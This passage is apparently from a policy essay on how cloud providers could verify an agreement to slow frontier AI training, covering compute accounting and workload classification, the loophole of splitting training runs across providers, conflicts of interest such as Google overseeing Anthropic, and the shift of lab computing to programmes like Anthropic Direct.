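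The most important information for an agreement to slow down would be whether a customer is training a model or serving users (workload classification) and how much computing a job has used (compute accounting). A cloud company can estimate both without reading the customer's data, using information such as the number of chips in use and the traffic between them. A training run of 10^26 operations, or about 69 million chip-hours, would occupy 30,000 chips for about 96 days, which is hard to hide from the company that owns the machines.

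A government could use these records to check that a lab had paused a training run. This would reduce the temptation to cheat, which undermines the agreement in the race model. In principle, a cloud company could also refuse to run a job that broke the rules. Jensen and colleagues raise the possibility of a supplier offering cheaper computing in return for a commitment to safety.

Competition between cloud companies makes this supervision less complete. If a lab split a run of 10^26 operations equally between two companies, each would see only half of it, and it might be that neither reported a job above the threshold. To detect this, the companies would have to share their records or send them all to a regulator. A single cloud company would see everything its labs did, but the government would depend entirely on that company's honesty.

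The cloud companies also have conflicts of interest. Google would be supervising Anthropic while selling Gemini, and could see from its records when a competitor was preparing a new model. As a shareholder in Anthropic, it would also want the lab to keep growing. A company in that position might report too much to its own AI team and too little to the government. Google also trains its own models on its own machines, so someone else would have to supervise Google.

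Compute thresholds have become less useful too, because Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Regulators could lower the threshold, but they would then have to examine many more computing jobs and would find it harder to tell a frontier training run from the experiments and reinforcement learning that labs routinely run.

The labs are moving some of their work away from the large clouds. Under a new programme called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five-year leases and reports that Anthropic expects the programme to provide a growing share of its computing. Most of Anthropic's commitments are already to suppliers other than Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Oversight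 of those three companies alone would miss much of the computing used by Anthropic, which they helped to build.
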